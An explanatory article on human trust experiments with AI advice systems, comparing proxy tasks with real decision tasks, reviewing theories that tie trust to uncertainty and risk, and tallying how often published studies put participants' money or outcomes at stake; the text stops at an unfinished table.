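# Proxy Tasks and Real Decision Tasks in Trust Experiments: Are Uncertainty and Risk Needed to Elicit Trust?

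## What are proxy tasks and real decision tasks in trust experiments?

In trust experiments, people use or judge an artificial intelligence (AI) system while researchers measure how much they trust it. Typically the system gives advice and the person makes the final decision. For example, a doctor might receive a suggested diagnosis, or a lender might receive a suggestion to refuse a loan. In *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023) counted 1,156 articles from 2000 to 2023 that measured human trust in AI.

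In some trust experiments, participants make a decision and bear its consequences. In others, they predict what the software will output, or rate it on a scale, and receive the same payment whatever they answer. A proxy task is a simplified task that stands in for the decision the researcher wants to learn about. According to most theories, trust arises only when a person faces uncertainty and could come to harm. Participants in proxy tasks usually risk nothing, so the worry is that these tasks may not elicit trust.

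A lending experiment shows the usual procedure. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) recruited 121 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, to assess loan applications from Lending Club, a platform where private individuals lent to one another. Each participant first practised on three applications and was told the right decision after each. The AI was wrong on one of the three, so that participants knew it could err. They then assessed twelve applications without feedback, deciding each time whether to lend. For each application, they saw six facts (the borrower's monthly income and credit score, the interest rate, the amount, the number of months and the monthly instalment) and the AI's recommendation, which was right on eight of the twelve. Some participants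 also saw an explanation, which was either the financial result that the AI predicted for each option or a score for how much each fact influenced the model. Participants earned $1.50, plus a bonus meant to encourage them to do their best.

Jakubik and colleagues measured how often people followed the recommendation and how often they made the correct decision; they did not measure trust. An experiment on trust normally adds a questionnaire, which can be as short as one statement. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had people work with a simulated AI that judged photographs of meals, and then rate their agreement with "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food" from 1 to 5. Other researchers use several items. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux,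 2021) reviewed 83 papers and found that researchers most often give the questionnaire once, after the interaction, though some repeat it after every case.

Most often, participants see the AI's recommendation before they make a decision. A minority of experimenters have participants decide first, then show them the advice and let them change their minds. This order is rare outside the laboratory, as Vereschak and colleagues point out, but it lets researchers see whether the advice changed anyone's decision. Sessions tend to be short. In *Who Should I Trust* (2023), participants judged a first batch of 20 cases alone before seeing any AI advice, and the entire study took about 20 minutes.

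### Trust and reliance

Only 22 of the 83 papers in that review defined trust. The definition they used most often comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people work with automatic equipment in settings such as aviation and process control. Lee and See define trust as an attitude in which a person who faces "uncertainty and vulnerability" expects an agent to help them reach their goals. The agent can be a machine or another person. Vulnerability means exposure to a loss if the agent fails.

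Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. Either can occur without the other. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to engage it. Conversely, Vereschak and colleagues imagine a patient who doesn't trust a doctor's suggestion but follows it because there is no other option.

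The share of recommendations that people followed in the lending experiment measures reliance, and trust is only one of the things that could have raised it. Participants did not need to know anything about credit, and someone who doesn't know what a good credit score looks like may follow the AI because they have no other basis for deciding. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a survey of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) note that a harder task may induce more reliance from the start. A questionnaire comes closer to measuring trust itself, but people can easily say they trust a system when they have nothing at stake.

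Even specialists struggle to use these terms consistently. Vereschak and colleagues define reliance as following a recommendation in one passage and as asking for one in another.

### One loan application, four tasks

Suppose a bank has an AI that helps assess loan applications, and a researcher wants to know how much loan officers will trust it.

The simplest proxy task leaves out the decision. In *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), a pilot study of automated loan decisions, 58 participants considered one male and one female applicant and rated their agreement with a series of statements on five-point scales. Such ratings can be interesting in themselves, because applicants have opinions about the systems used to assess them. The rating exercise becomes a proxy task when a researcher uses the ratings as evidence of how a loan officer would act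 on the AI's advice.

Forward simulation is a proxy task in which the participant sees the application and the AI's explanation, and must say what the AI will recommend. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) specifies that the person must predict the model's output, regardless of the true output. For example, a participant might see an application that should be rejected, notice that the AI has misread the applicant's income, and correctly answer "approve". Buçinca and colleagues used a version of this task in which they told participants the true fat content of each meal and asked only "What will the AI decide?" The equivalent for a loan would be to reveal that the borrower defaulted, and then ask what the AI will recommend.

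In a decision task, such as the one Jakubik and colleagues used, the participant decides about the loan with the AI's help. People have to study the AI in a forward simulation, as Buçinca and colleagues observe, but in a decision task they can attend to other things and choose whether and how to use it. The decisions in Jakubik and colleagues' study did not fund any loans or affect any borrowers, because the applications described loans from 2007 to 2018 that borrowers had already repaid or defaulted on.

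In a real decision task, the outcome affects the participant or someone else. A loan officer performs one when her approval releases the bank's money. Researchers can also build a small version in the laboratory. *Explainable AI and Information Processing*, by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, uses an investment game structured like a lending decision. An investor holds 10 units of money. If she keeps them, she and the borrower each end up with 10. If she invests, the borrower chooses whether to repay. She receives 20 if he repays, but if he doesn't, she gets nothing and he earns 30. The researchers paid participants at the end, so an investor who misjudged the borrower earned less.

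The boundary between the last two tasks is not entirely sharp. The bonus in the lending experiment attached a small real consequence to an otherwise pretend decision, but participants kept their base payment in any case, so they risked far less than someone who could lose the money they had lent. The word "actual" can also mislead. Buçinca and colleagues call their second task the actual decision-making task because participants judged the meals themselves, though they did not have to eat them.

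### Three levels of evaluation

Trust researchers have borrowed a three-level scheme that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed for testing explanations of machine-learning models, though trust was a side issue for them. Application-grounded evaluation puts real people on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the system's help. Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people but simplifies the task, so researchers can recruit lay participants in larger numbers and at lower cost. Forward simulation belongs to this level, as does asking people which of two explanations is better. Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people. The researcher instead measures a formal property that supposedly makes a model easy to understand, such as the small number of factors it uses.

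Doshi-Velez and Kim reserve the term "proxy tasks" for functionally grounded tests, which involve no people, while Buçinca and colleagues use it for simplified tasks that people perform. Only the second sense is useful for studying trust, because trust cannot be measured without participants. All four loan tasks have participants, so they fall on the upper two levels.

| Task | Question to the participant | What follows from the answer | Level |
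|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy task (rating) | Do you trust this system? | Nothing | Human-grounded |
| Forward simulation | What will the AI recommend? | Nothing for the borrower | Human-grounded |
| Decision task | Would you lend? | At most a bonus | Human-grounded, or application-grounded if the intended users take part |
| Real decision task | Will you lend? | Somebody gains or loses money | Application-grounded in a bank, human-grounded in a simplified game |

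The decision task is hard to classify. Doshi-Velez and Kim mostly have experts in mind for application-grounded work, though they also mention a homework-hint system judged by how well students do on a later test. Buçinca and colleagues state that participants need not be experts, as long as they are the system's intended users and perform its intended task. By that standard, the lay participants in the lending experiment might qualify, since Lending Club served private individuals, but they would not if they were assessing applications for a bank.

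A larger problem is that the scheme does not classify experiments by what anyone stands to lose. Experienced loan officers who review old applications for a flat fee are real experts doing a task close to the real one, but their answers have no consequences. The players in the investment game had a drastically simplified task but could lose money. The loan officers' study is more realistic by Doshi-Velez and Kim's criteria, yet only the game meets the condition in Lee and See's definition.

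### The dimensions on which tasks differ

Describing a task on several dimensions at once works better. Lai and colleagues propose four for AI-assisted decisions in general: the risk in the task, the expertise it requires, how subjective the decision is, and whether the right answer comes from human judgement (does this picture show a horse?) or from real-world events (did this borrower repay?). For experiments on trust, the useful dimensions are what the participant judges, what is at stake, how uncertain the outcome is, and who takes part and where.

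Participants can judge either the AI, as in forward simulation, where they predict its answer, or the matter on which the AI gives advice. Buçinca and colleagues used the same 24 photographs and nearly the same explanations for both tasks, but the tasks differed in uncertainty as well as in what participants judged. Those who predicted the AI's answer already knew the fat content, while those who made their own decision had to work it out.

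The stakes in trust experiments range from nothing to a person's income. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), 285 people evaluated pieces of financial advice for a payment of $3. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) had 1,430 people talk with a chatbot that recommended an investment, then immediately rate their trust in it and the perceived risk of following its recommendation. Neither study put participants' own money at risk. *Missing Pieces* (2024), by contrast, was a field study of gig drivers who tried out a tool that recommended work schedules. Its questionnaire included an item, adapted from an older one, about whether a system's actions will have a harmful outcome. For these drivers, the outcome was their earnings while following the schedule. A driver answering that item has expenses such as rent to consider, whereas someone with a fixed fee and an imaginary portfolio mostly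 has to imagine the harm.

Uncertainty and stakes are different things, although they usually occur together in real life. About 80% of the loans in Jakubik and colleagues' data were fully repaid, so the probability of repayment is known for loans in general, but the outcome of any single loan is uncertain. Vereschak and colleagues distinguish this from situations in which nobody knows the probabilities, such as a new treatment with unknown side effects. A participant who guesses for a flat fee whether a stranger repaid a loan faces uncertainty but has nothing at stake. If participants were told the answers and paid for each correct one, they would have stakes without uncertainty. Only a task that combines the two fits Lee and See's definition.

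A paid volunteer at a home computer and a loan officer at a bank may differ in their knowledge, their habits and whom they must answer to. Lai and colleagues note that many experiments recruit lay people for tasks that call for experts, and that expertise and risk tend to go together. So when results differ between a study with professionals and a study with volunteers, the stakes are only one possible explanation.

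Separating these dimensions makes the central question fairly precise. If researchers remove risk from a task and keep the rest, does that change what they measure? People with nothing to lose may report somewhat more trust than they would with their own money at stake, all by about the same amount. This would distort the absolute levels of trust but leave comparisons intact, so an explanation that earned more trust in the laboratory would still earn more in a real decision at a bank. The problem would be more serious if risk changed which explanation people trust, or if answers given without risk reflected a general good opinion of the system that has little to do with willingness to depend on it.

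## Why do theories of trust require uncertainty and risk?

The idea that trust requires risk is older than research on AI. Sociologists and management scholars developed it to explain how people depend on one another, and researchers on automation and AI adopted it with few changes. Benk and colleagues take it as given that trust emerges where people face uncertainty, risk and interdependence. The reasons behind the idea matter for experiments because only some of them apply to a participant who answers questions for a flat fee.

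### Uncertainty, loss and choice

Lee and See observe that trust guides people's reliance on automation when it is too complex, or its circumstances too unexpected, for them to understand it fully in practice. A loan officer who could follow every step from the application to the AI's recommendation could check the recommendation herself, so her general opinion of the AI would make no difference. In *Trust Us*, which compares the two definitions of trust that AI researchers cite most, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) add that trust is irrelevant when the agent is certain to help.

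Uncertainty alone is not enough, because people are uncertain about many things that don't affect them. The outcome must also matter to them. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) write in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* that being vulnerable implies having something important to lose.

In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000, first published in 1988), the sociologist Luhmann adds that trust, unlike confidence, requires a choice. People are confident when they expect things to go well and don't consider alternatives. For example, they leave home each morning without a weapon and assume that cars will not suddenly leave the road and hit them on a Sunday walk. People trust when they choose to take a risk that they could have avoided by giving up some advantage. A buyer can decline a used car that could turn out to be defective, and parents can decide not to leave a babysitter alone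 in the apartment.

The difference between confidence and trust is clearest after a disappointment. A confident person blames something external, while a person who trusted regrets the choice. For Luhmann, what matters is whether the disappointment depends on the person's own earlier decision, regardless of how probable it was. He separates risk from danger in the same way. Two people in the same situation can therefore differ. A patient who sees a doctor because that is what ill people do has confidence in medicine, while a patient who first weighs the visit against staying at home is showing trust.

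Vereschak and colleagues apply the distinction between confidence and trust to advice. A patient with a mild illness who accepts a harmless treatment without considering alternatives is confident in the doctor's advice. If the illness is severe and the treatment could have serious side effects, the patient may look for alternatives, and deciding to follow the advice after all suggests trust. A participant who receives a flat fee and accepts an AI's recommendation without considering alternatives resembles the patient with the mild illness.

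Luhmann also sets a stricter condition, that trust is only possible where the possible damage may be greater than the advantage. Otherwise, he writes, people would simply calculate and accept the risk. This is hard to defend, because a lender who stands to gain $10 or lose $100 can calculate too, and she should lend if she thinks repayment is more than about 91% likely. The condition would also exclude every experiment that pays a bonus for right answers and deducts nothing for wrong ones. Luhmann also remarks that trust is only required where a bad outcome would make people regret what they did. This is more useful because it can include those experiments, since people can regret missing a bonus.

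An article in The Hedgehog Review (2001) distinguishes confidence from trust differently. According to this article, people need trust when they cannot predict what others will do, as with strangers. A participant who has learned from long practice that an AI is right 80% of the time would then need less trust than a beginner. For Luhmann, the practice would make no difference as long as the participant could still regret following the AI's advice. Mayer and colleagues show that predictability cannot replace trust. A boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news is predictable, but his employees will not risk bringing him any.

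### A willingness to take risks

Mayer and colleagues found that earlier work left it unclear whether risk comes before trust, is the same thing as trust, or results from it. They addressed this by separating the attitude of trust from the act that may follow. They define trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, based on the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the trusting person, whether or not that person can monitor or control them.

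In their model, trust in a person depends on that person's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity, and on the truster's general tendency to trust others. The truster compares this trust with the risk they perceive in the situation, and acts if the trust is greater. A supervisor could be willing for months to let an employee handle an important account, but she takes a risk only when she hands it over.

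Perceived risk has an unusually narrow meaning here. It covers only the situation apart from the trusting person's beliefs about the other party, such as how much the account is worth. Including those beliefs would count the same doubt twice in the comparison, because a supervisor who thought the employee careless would both trust him less and see more risk.

People also take risks that do not involve trust. Mayer and colleagues argue that a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it, because the farmer does not become vulnerable to another party. Their definition covers only parties that seem to act with a will of their own, so it does not obviously extend to software. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi and Miller (2020) respond that people attribute intentions to AI models even though these are tools, and they limit their account of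 trust in AI to cases where people do so.

Wisniewski and colleagues use the model to reconcile Mayer and colleagues' view of trust with Lee and See's. A driver may say that she trusts her navigation system to find the best route in rush hour, and still stay on her usual road. Lee and See would call the attitude she expresses in words trust. Wisniewski and colleagues interpret Mayer and colleagues' "willingness" as an intention, which the driver expresses by staying on her usual road. On their account, people form this intention by weighing the attitude against perceived risk.

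The two models, however, define the risk differently. For Wisniewski and colleagues, it is the risk of not using the system, such as getting stuck on the usual road, so more risk makes people more inclined to use it. For Mayer and colleagues, it is the risk of trusting, so more risk makes people hold back. An experimenter who raises the risk may be raising either one, or both if a wrong answer carries the same penalty whether it came from the person or the system.

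### Risk as a prerequisite for trust in AI

Jacovi and Miller turn the general idea into a test for AI experiments. In their account, a user trusts an AI model if she believes it will keep to some explicit or implicit contract, such as making correct predictions, and if she accepts vulnerability to what it does. They conclude that trust requires perceived risk, which means the user must see some event as undesirable and as possible but not certain. A loan officer meets both conditions if she would mind a default and understands that the AI's credit score could be wrong. If she already knows the right answer, she doesn't depend on the AI, and its advice can't harm her.

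They conclude from this that researchers who ask people whether they trust a model on some trivial task are measuring neither trust nor trustworthiness. To show how much this would rule out, Jacovi and Miller examined ERASER, a collection of seven language datasets that researchers use to test explanations. For each dataset, they considered whether a person would need much effort to do the task alone, using the length of the text as a rough measure, and whether a wrong answer could lead to anything undesirable. Only two or three of the seven met both conditions. In one of these, the AI works out from a long scientific article whether a treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference. Jacovi and Miller set both thresholds by judgement, so the exact count does not mean much, but the effort condition makes sense because someone who can do a task in seconds does not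 depend on a machine for it.

They are also doubtful about forward simulation. It can show whether users anticipate what a model will do, which Jacovi and Miller consider the purpose of trusting it. But it assumes that users trust the model and does not verify that they do.

Uncertainty and vulnerability overlap in all these accounts. Vereschak and colleagues adopt Lee and See's definition but remark that its mention of uncertainty seems redundant because vulnerability already includes it. Vulnerability does require some uncertainty about the outcome, since a person certain that the AI would fail would face a known loss, and a person certain that it would succeed would face none. But "uncertainty" can also mean not knowing the odds, which vulnerability does not require. Someone who bets on a fair coin is vulnerable and knows the odds exactly. Vereschak and colleagues acknowledge that Lee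 and See's definition is the only one in their review to draw attention to outcomes whose likelihood people cannot estimate. Experimenters have another reason to keep both words, because participants who are paid a flat fee for guessing are uncertain but not vulnerable.

### Is risk part of the meaning of trust?

Writers on trust agree that it has something to do with risk, but this can mean at least three things:

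- Risk is part of the meaning of trust.
- Trust arises only where there is risk.
- People's behaviour reveals their trust only where there is risk.

An experimenter could accept any one of these claims and reject the others, and they have different consequences for the design of a study.

The definitions support the claim about meaning only in a modest form, in which a person who trusts must have a risky situation in mind but need not be in one. A woman can be willing to lend her neighbour her car before the neighbour has asked, and Mayer and colleagues state that nobody needs to risk anything in order to trust. Similarly, a participant at her desk can truthfully report that she would trust an AI with her savings. But Buçinca and colleagues' questionnaire item, about trusting the AI to assess the fat content of food, does not give participants a risky situation to think about. One participant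 might picture a quiz, and another a heart patient planning a diet.

Luhmann would object that a willingness that never leads to a decision is not trust, because trust requires some engagement from the person. But he describes trust as part of a decision, while AI researchers mostly treat it as an attitude that can precede one. Vereschak and colleagues found 11 definitions in the experimental papers they reviewed and classified all of them as describing an attitude. Only three mentioned vulnerability, so most of the definitions experimenters use leave out the risk that theorists may consider essential to trust.

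Frederiksen's *Trust in the face of uncertainty*, an interview study of trust between people, raises a different objection. It concludes that trust and risk are different ways of perceiving the social world and managing uncertainty, rather than two elements of the same decision. On this view, people work to contain risk in order to maintain trust. If this is right, someone who trusts completely may not be thinking about risk at all.

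If perceived risk includes how likely the AI seems to fail, Jacovi and Miller's definition implies that a user who trusts an AI so much that she cannot imagine it failing does not trust it, because she perceives no risk. Luhmann could call her confident rather than trusting, but researchers who ask participants how risky a task felt still could not interpret a low rating. It may mean that the stakes were trivial or that the participant had complete faith in the AI. Using the narrow sense of perceived risk in Mayer and colleagues' model, researchers can separate these explanations by asking how bad a wrong answer would be and, in a separate question, how likely the AI is to give one.

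### Does trust arise only where there is risk?

Theorists often write that people need trust only under risk. Stuck and Tomlinson reviewed the foundational theories and concluded that trust is necessary only when risk exists or people perceive it. But people can trust something without needing to. A user who has watched an AI answer a thousand questions correctly will probably expect the next answer to be right, whether or not anything depends on it. Jacovi and Miller list past performance, such as a doctor's long history of correct diagnoses, among the causes of trust, and people can learn about a track record without risking anything.

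In Mayer and colleagues' model, risk matters only when a person decides whether to act on trust, and is not a cause of trust itself. They write that the level of trust may stay constant while the stakes, the balance of power and the available alternatives determine its consequences. If so, an experimenter who raises the stakes should see a change in what people do but little change in their trust ratings. The model also allows for an indirect effect, because the context influences how able or well-meaning the other party seems.

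Risk may also affect trust through attention. Participants with money at stake may examine the advice more closely, notice errors they would otherwise have missed, and trust the AI less for good reason. Researchers cannot determine the size of such effects from theory, so they have run experiments that vary the risk. Stuck and Tomlinson describe this research as limited. They report that the presence of risk and the perceived risk of the situation affect people's behaviour towards automation, and that trust has a strong negative relationship with perceived "relational" risk. If relational risk means the risk a person sees in depending on a particular partner, the second finding means little more than that people distrust partners they consider risky. Neither finding shows that trust cannot arise without risk.

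### Does behaviour reveal trust without risk?

The claim about behaviour has much better support. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a colleague she doesn't trust, because she knows that a powerful manager would punish him for harming her. To an observer, she appears to trust him. They add that people can also cooperate without trust when the other party's motives happen to suit them, or when nothing that matters to them is at stake. A participant on flat pay has nothing that matters to her at stake, so she may accept the AI's recommendation because she trusts it or because she wants to finish quickly. Benk and colleagues use the term "reliance without trust" for acting on an AI's output with little or no trust in it.

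Adding risk doesn't fully solve the problem, because people with no real alternative may still follow advice they don't trust. Others may not use a system they do trust, so Wisniewski and colleagues want experimenters to control for obstacles such as a heavy workload before treating use as a sign of trust.

This argument concerns behaviour, so it leaves open whether researchers can measure trust by asking people about it when nothing is at stake. Vereschak and colleagues think questionnaires can capture what people feel and think. Jacovi and Miller would dismiss the answers if the task was trivial. Wisniewski and colleagues take a position in between. In their view, people who answer the question "To what degree do you trust the AI?" are reporting how trustworthy it seems to them, and such reports frequently conflict with what people do.

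For a researcher who follows Lee and See, a respondent's own report of her trust in an AI may be enough to measure that trust, if she is thinking of a situation in which she could lose something. The report is a poor predictor of whether she will act on the AI's advice, because that depends on the risk as well as on her opinion of the AI.

### When is advice worth checking?

Mayer and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion that people with little trust in others monitor their work more. By the same reasoning, a researcher might treat accepting AI advice without checking it as a sign of trust. A short calculation, which is not taken from these texts, shows when that inference is sound.

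Suppose a participant receives an AI's recommendation on a question that has a right answer. She gains G if her final answer is right and loses L if it is wrong, so the difference between the two is G + L. She believes that the advice is right with probability p. She can also check it at a cost c, which may be money or simply time and effort that she values at that amount, and the check reveals the truth. On average she can expect:

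- if she accepts the advice unchecked: pG − (1 − p)L
- if she checks first: G − c

Accepting unchecked is better when (1 − p)(G + L) is smaller than c. The first quantity is what she expects the AI's errors to cost her, and c is the price of avoiding them. Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > 1 − c/(G + L)

With a check that costs $0.05, the threshold rises quickly with the stakes:

| Difference between a right and a wrong answer | Accept unchecked if p is above | What someone with p = 0.80 should do |
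|---|---|---|
| $0 (flat pay) | No threshold: checking never pays | Accept |
| $0.10 | 0.50 | Accept |
| $0.20 | 0.75 | Accept |
| $1 | 0.95 | Check |
| $10 | 0.995 | Check |

A participant who believes that the AI is right 80% of the time can spend five cents to check its answer. When 10 cents is at stake, her expected loss from accepting the answer unchecked is two cents, so she should accept it. When $1 is at stake, the expected loss is 20 cents, so she should check. Her opinion of the AI is the same in both cases, but a researcher who treated reliance as a measure of trust would wrongly conclude that the higher stakes had made her trust it less.

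When participants earn the same amount whether or not they are right, any check that takes effort is a waste. A participant who thinks the AI is right 99% of the time should accept its advice unchecked, and so should one who thinks it is right 10% of the time, so researchers can't infer trust from reliance. Some participants do like to be right for its own sake, which works like a small stake. But the researcher doesn't know how large that stake is, and so can't tell whether someone who checks distrusts the AI or just hates making mistakes.

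Very high stakes also make trust hard to measure. When $10 depends on the answer, even someone who is 99% sure the AI is right should pay five cents to check. Almost everybody will check, so the researcher cannot distinguish people with slight doubts from people who think the AI is useless. Larger stakes therefore do not always give a better measurement. Behaviour separates participants best when the confidence level above which checking is no longer worthwhile falls somewhere in the middle of their range of beliefs.

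The effort and vulnerability that Jacovi and Miller look for in a task correspond roughly to c and G + L. The calculation supports their view that both matter, but it also shows that their ratio determines the threshold. If checking took no effort, anyone with the slightest doubt would check, however small the stakes.

The threshold assumes that participants are neutral toward risk and that a check exposes every error. Participants who dislike risk will want to be surer of the AI before they skip a check, which raises the threshold. A less reliable check lowers it. If a loan officer's call to the applicant's employer would expose only half of the AI's errors, the call is worth half as much to her, and at a $1 difference the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.90. Also, p covers only the expectation that the advice is right, which is one part of trust as an attitude.

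### When checking is impossible

People often have no way to check whether an answer is correct. The participants in Jakubik and colleagues' lending experiment, for example, could not find out whether the borrower had repaid. If they disagreed with the AI, they could only choose between its answer and their own.

Let s be the chance the participant gives her own answer of being right. Her expected payoff is pG − (1 − p)L if she follows the AI and sG − (1 − s)L if she follows her own judgement. The difference is (p − s)(G + L), which is positive whenever p is greater than s. If she gives the AI an 80% chance of being right and herself 65%, she should follow the AI whether the stakes are ten cents or a thousand dollars. This holds even if she dislikes risk, because the AI's answer offers a better chance of the same prize. Higher stakes add as much risk to ignoring the AI as to following it.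 Flat pay is the only case in which she has no financial reason to prefer either answer.

Fewer participants should therefore accept the advice unchecked as the stakes rise if they can verify it, but if they can't, they should follow it about as often for a large reward as for a small one. If they don't, something other than the stakes themselves must have changed, and effort is a likely candidate. Participants who could earn more may study the application harder and become surer of their own answers. This raises s, so they follow the AI less often even though they trust it just as much. Experiments with real payoffs can test both predictions.

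Whether participants follow the AI in this situation depends on how they rate it compared with themselves. Someone with a low opinion of the AI will still follow it if she has an even lower opinion of her own judgement. This is a good reason for researchers to also measure participants' self-confidence, as Vereschak and colleagues recommend.

The prediction that stakes make no difference also assumes that both kinds of mistake cost the same, which is rarely true of lending. If the lender in the earlier example gains $10 when the borrower repays, loses $100 when he defaults, and loses nothing by refusing, she needs to be about 91% sure of repayment before she lends. She should therefore refuse if the AI recommends lending and she believes it is 80% likely to be right. Doubling both amounts would not change her decision. If the possible loss were only $30, she would need to be just 75% sure,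 and she should lend. An experimenter who raises only the penalty for bad loans can therefore make participants reject more recommendations to lend without changing how much they trust the AI.

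## Why do researchers use simplified tasks, and how often do these include risk?

Researchers learn most about trust from behaviour when participants can lose something by answering wrongly, but in most trust experiments they can't. Researchers have good practical reasons for simplifying their tasks, but few of these would stop them from putting a small amount of money at stake.

### Practical reasons for simplifying

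Ethics rules are the clearest obstacle to realism. A researcher can't let a patient take the wrong drug to see whether a doctor trusts an AI. Participants know this. Vereschak and colleagues mention a simulated emergency evacuation that participants rated 1.5 out of 7 for credibility. Taking small sums from people is less objectionable, but it can conflict with fair pay. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed how researchers pay online workers in studies of AI-assisted decisions, and found that a few set their rates by the minimum wage. Participants paid at that rate would earn less than the minimum if they lost money for a wrong answer.

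Experts are also scarce and expensive. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) examined research on whether people's trust in an AI matches how trustworthy it is. They found that 67.4% of the user studies recruited non-experts, often because the researchers had designed a task that required no training. Some studies gave lay people specialised work, such as military tasks. Mehrotra and colleagues suspect that suitable experts were hard to find, because every study of automated driving recruited licensed drivers, while only three other experiments recruited experts. Lay people can still risk losing money in an experiment, but they don't face the stakes that come with a job, such as a doctor's responsibility for her patients.

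Researchers also need to know the right answers, because they can't tell whether a participant was right to trust the AI unless they know whether the AI was right. With a real loan, it may take years to find out, and if the loan officer refuses it, nobody ever learns whether the borrower would have repaid. Old cases with known outcomes solve this problem, so researchers often choose tasks for which such data exist. Lai and colleagues attribute the many studies on whether a defendant will reoffend to a few popular datasets, and the scarcity of studies on hiring to a lack of datasets. Old cases also allow immediate feedback, which participants received in 60% of the quantitative studies that Vereschak and colleagues reviewed. Participants waited a day in one study and weeks in another. The drawback is that a decision about an old case cannot affect the person it concerns, although researchers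 who know the right answers can easily pay participants for accuracy.

The need for large samples pushes researchers towards participants who are cheap and easy to recruit. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher needs about 64 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between them. Finding 128 lay people on a crowdsourcing website is much easier than finding 128 radiologists. In Vereschak and colleagues' review, crowdsourced studies averaged 340 participants, and the others averaged 51. Large samples also limit the stakes a researcher can afford. With 340 participants, bonuses of up to $1 each cost at most $340, but bonuses of up to $100 each could cost $34,000.

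Researchers also use simplified tasks to control the AI's errors. In one experiment that Mehrotra and colleagues describe, participants worked with a system that was right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and the researchers measured how much they reported trusting it. According to Vereschak and colleagues, the effect of an early mistake on trust is unlikely to fade, so some experimenters make sure that the AI's first recommendations are correct. Researchers can control errors by selecting cases that a working AI got right or wrong, or by writing the output themselves without an AI, a method known as Wizard of Oz. Lai and colleagues list 11 papers that used this method. Neither approach suits real decisions, because deliberately showing a doctor a wrong diagnosis could injure a patient.

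Finally, sessions are short. More than a third of the studies in Vereschak and colleagues' review lasted an hour or less, and participants spent only about 35 minutes of that time interacting with the system. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) used a questionnaire after a single session to evaluate an AI tool for systematic literature reviews, which usually take months. Participants who expected the tool to save them more time also reported more trust in output they had not checked (a correlation of 0.30). But none of them completed a review, so they had neither saved any time nor learned how an unnoticed error would affect them. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) repeats a criticism by Glikson and Woolley, who reviewed two decades of research on trust in AI, that the field lacks longer-term studies in "higher stakes environments".

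### How often do experiments include risk?

How often these tasks include risk depends on whose risk one counts. Lai and colleagues classify tasks as having high, low or artificial stakes. They consider most tasks in law, medicine, finance and education high-stakes. Leisure tasks, such as judging a music recommendation, and invented tasks, such as predicting which food an alien would like, are mostly low-stakes. The stakes of workplace tasks vary, since deciding whom to promote matters more than sorting emails by topic. They could not assign a level to general tests of AI, such as recognising objects in pictures, because the stakes depend on what people use the AI for.

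By this classification, most studies of AI-assisted decisions concern high-stakes fields. But the classification describes the decision outside the laboratory. An online worker who predicts whether a stranger will reoffend counts as doing a high-stakes task, even if her pay does not depend on her answer and the defendant's case ended years ago. Lai and colleagues themselves worry about studies in high-stakes fields whose participants and consequences do not match reality.

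Vereschak and colleagues examined the consequences of participants' decisions. They found 12 studies with no element of vulnerability. Of the 65 quantitative studies, 20 had real consequences and 48 had virtual ones, such as losing points in a game, crashing a simulated car or injuring an imaginary person. These counts add up to 68, so at least three studies must have used both.

Money was at stake in 12 of the 20 studies with real consequences. Eight of these only paid bonuses for good performance, while four also deducted money for mistakes, so participants could lose money in about 6% of the quantitative studies. Other studies used penalties that didn't involve money. Three made participants wait a few seconds after each wrong decision, and two made them waste mental effort, for example on a long puzzle that they eventually lost. Since most papers in the review did not define trust, many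 researchers may never have asked whether their task met a definition that requires vulnerability.

Mehrotra and colleagues report a much higher figure, with some element of risk in 78.3% of 46 user studies. They distinguish between explicit and implicit risk, using criteria from earlier work by Miller. Under these criteria, misplaced trust must have a downside, and participants must be aware of it throughout the experiment so that they can adjust their behavior. They treat risk as explicit when the experiment itself penalizes misplaced trust, for example with lost points or a smaller bonus. They treat it as implicit when researchers rely on participants to know that the task would be dangerous in real life. For example, a participant who lets a simulated car steer faces only implicit risk if a crash affects neither her score nor her pay.

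Mehrotra and colleagues appear to leave implicit risk out of the 78.3%. They find it difficult to argue that participants in such studies showed trust at all, since people could rely on a bad system without consequences. But the same objection applies to points, unless participants care about their score. Points account for more than half of the 78.3%, since 45.7% of the studies used them, while 21.7% used performance bonuses. In the only study that involved physical danger, participants took apart the kind of battery used in electric vehicles.

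The gap between this 78.3% and the 31% of studies that had real consequences in Vereschak and colleagues' review doesn't show that practice improved, because only the higher figure includes game points. If only bonuses and the battery task count, about 11 of Mehrotra and colleagues' 46 studies (24%) had real consequences. If virtual consequences count as well, roughly four out of five studies in each review had some form of risk.

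Even these adjusted figures are only roughly comparable. Vereschak and colleagues searched one digital library, up to January 2021, for studies in which the participant made the final decision. Mehrotra and colleagues covered work on appropriate trust from 2012 to June 2022, including many military and driving tasks. The reviews also seem to treat simulators differently, although Vereschak is an author of both. The earlier review counts a simulated car accident as a virtual consequence, while the later one treats the danger of driving as implicit risk unless the experiment adds a penalty.

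| Review | Studies covered | Some risk, real or virtual | Real consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
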